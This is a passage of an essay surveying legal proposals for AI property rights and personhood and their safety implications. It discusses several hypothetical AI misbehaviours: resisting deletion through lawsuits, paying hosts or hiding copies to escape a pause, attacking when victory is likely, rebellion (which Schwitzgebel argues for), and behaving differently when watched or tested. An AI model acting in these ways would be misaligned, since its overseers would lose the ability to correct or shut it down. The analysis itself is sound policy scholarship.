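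A human fortune usually shrinks as its owners spend it, pay tax on it and divide it among their heirs. An AI system does not grow old, and it could reinvest everything it earned. Suppose that AI systems own 1 per cent of all wealth and that their wealth grows by 10 per cent a year, while people's grows by 3 per cent. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 70 years. If their wealth grew by 20 per cent a year, this would take about 30 years.

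Salib and Goldstein reply that a rich AI system is dangerous only if it expects to gain more by attacking than by trading. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting would get each side 40 per cent on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives them more.

But the odds may not stay even. If the AI systems had a 90 per cent chance of winning the same war, they could expect 72 per cent of all resources and people only 8 per cent. A peaceful bargain could then leave people with little more than 8 per cent. Property rights might therefore prevent a war without preventing gradual disempowerment.

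A tax could slow the process. In the example with 10 per cent growth, an annual tax of about 6.4 per cent on AI systems' wealth would stop their share from rising. Salib and Goldstein expect governments to avoid extreme taxes on AI systems because such taxes would destroy the gains from trade. A government that depended on AI-run businesses might find even a moderate tax hard to impose.

Human ownership offers another kind of protection. Arbel and colleagues would require identifiable human beings to own their A-corp, and they list AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment among the objections to it. Under the ownership rule, AI systems could not come to own most wealth. They could still decide how to use most of it, though, and there might be few human owners.

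The rule also partly conflicts with the argument for deterrence. If the human owners regularly withdraw the profits, the AI managers have less to lose from a fine. But if the profits stay in the company for the managers to use, the owners hold shares in wealth they do not control.

### Switching off a system that has rights

If a model could sue over its own destruction, its developer might have to defend the decision in court, and a rich AI system could afford good lawyers. It could also pay several hosting companies to keep copies running. Brakel mainly wants people to stay in control, and he doubts that fines or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system the way punishment deters a person.

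Salib and Goldstein do not propose giving AI systems every right that people have. They think that rights to privacy, to copy themselves and to improve their own abilities would probably make people less safe. The law could attach duties to the rights it does grant. AI systems might have to get human approval before improving themselves, stay out of politics and the arms trade, record how they use computing power, and give regulators copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much power a violation could give the system, since a forbidden upgrade might not cause harm until much later.

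Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite and override AI systems' rights if the systems did something terrible. That may be true, but it would happen only after the harm. Ordinary court proceedings would also be far too slow for an emergency like Knight Capital's 45-minute trading failure.

A law could deal with this by treating a pause differently from deletion. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) has the subtitle *Rights-Balancing and Due Process Harmonize AI Rights with AI Safety*. Due process means fair legal procedure, which could come after a pause because a paused program can resume where it stopped. An official could pause a system at once and hold a hearing later, but would need a judge's approval before deleting it. Such a rule might also build trust, since a system that expected a fair hearing would have less reason to attack first. But the pause has to reach every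 copy, and a system that had already hidden some copies could ignore the hearing.

### When to grant rights

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late. If people gave rights to systems they could still dominate, they would be giving up something valuable, and more capable systems would then have evidence that people intended to cooperate. A promise made only after AI became dangerous would look much less sincere.

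Salib and Goldstein also recognise a reason to delay granting AI systems property rights. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children tend to make bad ones, and current AI systems sometimes make bad contracts too. An agent like Claudius, which ran a shop at Anthropic, could quickly lose its property to anyone who flattered it. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights as soon as AI systems can benefit from using them.

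Property rights granted early could be hard to take back. By the time a problem appeared, many people might be working for AI systems, lending to them or selling to them, and they would lose money if the law changed.

### Do small grants of rights spread?

Some critics expect limited property rights to lead to much broader ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) points out that law develops by analogy, so lawyers could use the rights of companies as a precedent for AI. *Tool or Colleague?* says arguments for AI rights follow the same path as earlier claims for companies, fetuses, animals and trees. *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), by the lawyer Katherine Forrest, calls legal personhood a flexible and political concept that has changed throughout American history.

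The history of American companies partly supports this fear. In 1819 the Supreme Court said a corporation had only the attributes its charter gave it. By 1886 it treated corporations as persons entitled to the equal protection of the laws. In 1978 it allowed them to spend money on referendum campaigns, and in 2010 it removed limits on their spending on independent political advertising. Corporate personhood in the United States therefore extends to free speech, although Brakel writes that it stops well short of that. Companies paid for many of these cases with money their property rights had allowed them to earn.

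American companies have long had property rights, but they cannot vote for Congress or the president, and since 1906 the Supreme Court has denied them the right to refuse to give evidence against themselves. Salib and Goldstein add that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections. So property rights can last a long time without leading to full political rights, though they did lead to political influence for American companies.

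American courts often justified companies' rights as protection for the people behind them, such as shareholders or members. That reasoning gives little support to rights for an AI system that owns itself, because there may be nobody behind it, but it fits a company with human owners and an AI manager much better. Keeping human owners for the sake of accountability may therefore also let the AI manager use the company's right to speak. If an AI system acted through such a company, a court might strike down a duty to stay out of politics like the one Salib and Goldstein suggest.

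Companies are also a poor guide to how quickly AI systems could gain and use rights. Companies took nearly two centuries to gain these rights, and people had to make each decision. Brakel notes that AI systems could multiply overnight, produce political speech at almost no cost and bring lawsuits themselves. If they could also vote, a system could gain votes by copying itself, which would defeat the principle of one person, one vote.

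### Reasons other than safety

In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman distinguishes instrumental from inherent reasons for legal personality. An instrumental reason is that recognising something as a person would be useful. For example, some law reformers have proposed a legal entity to take responsibility for a driverless car. An inherent reason is that a being is entitled to recognition because of what it is, as humans are.

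Salib and Goldstein defend rights for AI systems as a means of making people safer, so their reasons can also support taking those rights away if the rights make people less safe. Inherent rights would be harder to withdraw. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* makes a related contrast between companies, which a state creates by registering them, and human beings, who already exist and whom the state only recognises. If some AI systems were natural persons too, the state would have to recognise them, and would need measurable signs to identify them.

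Nobody yet knows what those signs are. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) warns that people may sacrifice real human interests for no one's benefit if they give full rights to systems that feel nothing, but may commit a terrible wrong if they deny rights to systems that matter as much as people do.

People's emotional reactions to an AI system are not a reliable guide to its moral standing. Brakel reports that more than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had retired. In *Humanlike* (2026), a book defending AI rights, Schwitzgebel argues that designers should make AI systems provoke emotional reactions that fit their moral standing. He also argues that systems with humanlike standing should be able and inclined to rebel if people mistreat them. Such a design would protect the systems, but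 it conflicts with designing AI to accept correction or shutdown.

Even if an AI system could suffer, property might not be what it needed most. A suffering animal needs someone to stop hurting it, and a bank account would not help. Salib and Goldstein answer that people know very little about what is good for AI systems, so it may be better to let the systems choose for themselves. Their argument applies only to systems that understand their own interests and have something to sell.

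*Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) rejects the whole question, arguing that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. That challenges the inherent argument more than the instrumental one, since the law gives rights to companies, which also have no feelings. *Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also separates rights from sentience and argues, among other things, that rights for AI agents could limit the power that a few companies have over AI systems. But a company that trained an agent to share its aims could keep much of that power even if the agent owned its earnings.

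### Duties without rights

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed legal personhood for AI in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They argued that it was morally unnecessary and that people would struggle to hold an "electronic person" to account when it violated their rights. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly answers the second objection, because an AI system with money can pay damages, though only up to what it owns.

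Joel Leibo and colleagues take a more flexible view in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). Like Kurki's bundle theory, their approach separates the elements of personhood, so a society can give different AI systems different combinations for different purposes. One combination, liability without protection from deletion, has a precedent in maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship to pay for damage it has caused. This combination would compensate victims but would not give the AI system the secure property that Salib and Goldstein's argument requires.

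Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would place duties on AI agents without first giving them rights. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), they propose that developers train agents, especially those that work for governments, to obey a broad set of laws. An agent would be loyal to the person it served but refuse orders to break the law. Salib and Goldstein say this approach relies on training AI systems to have an internal motive to obey the law, while their own proposal relies on external incentives such as the loss of money.

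An agent trained in this way would not need to own anything. But Salib and Goldstein are concerned with systems whose training has partly failed. A system that learned to obey the law only while someone was watching might still respond to the prospect of losing its property. The two approaches are compatible, but the training is easier to test. Developers can already give an agent an illegal order and see whether it refuses, though the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. Nobody can observe how a system powerful enough to threaten people would weigh trade against attack until such a system exists.
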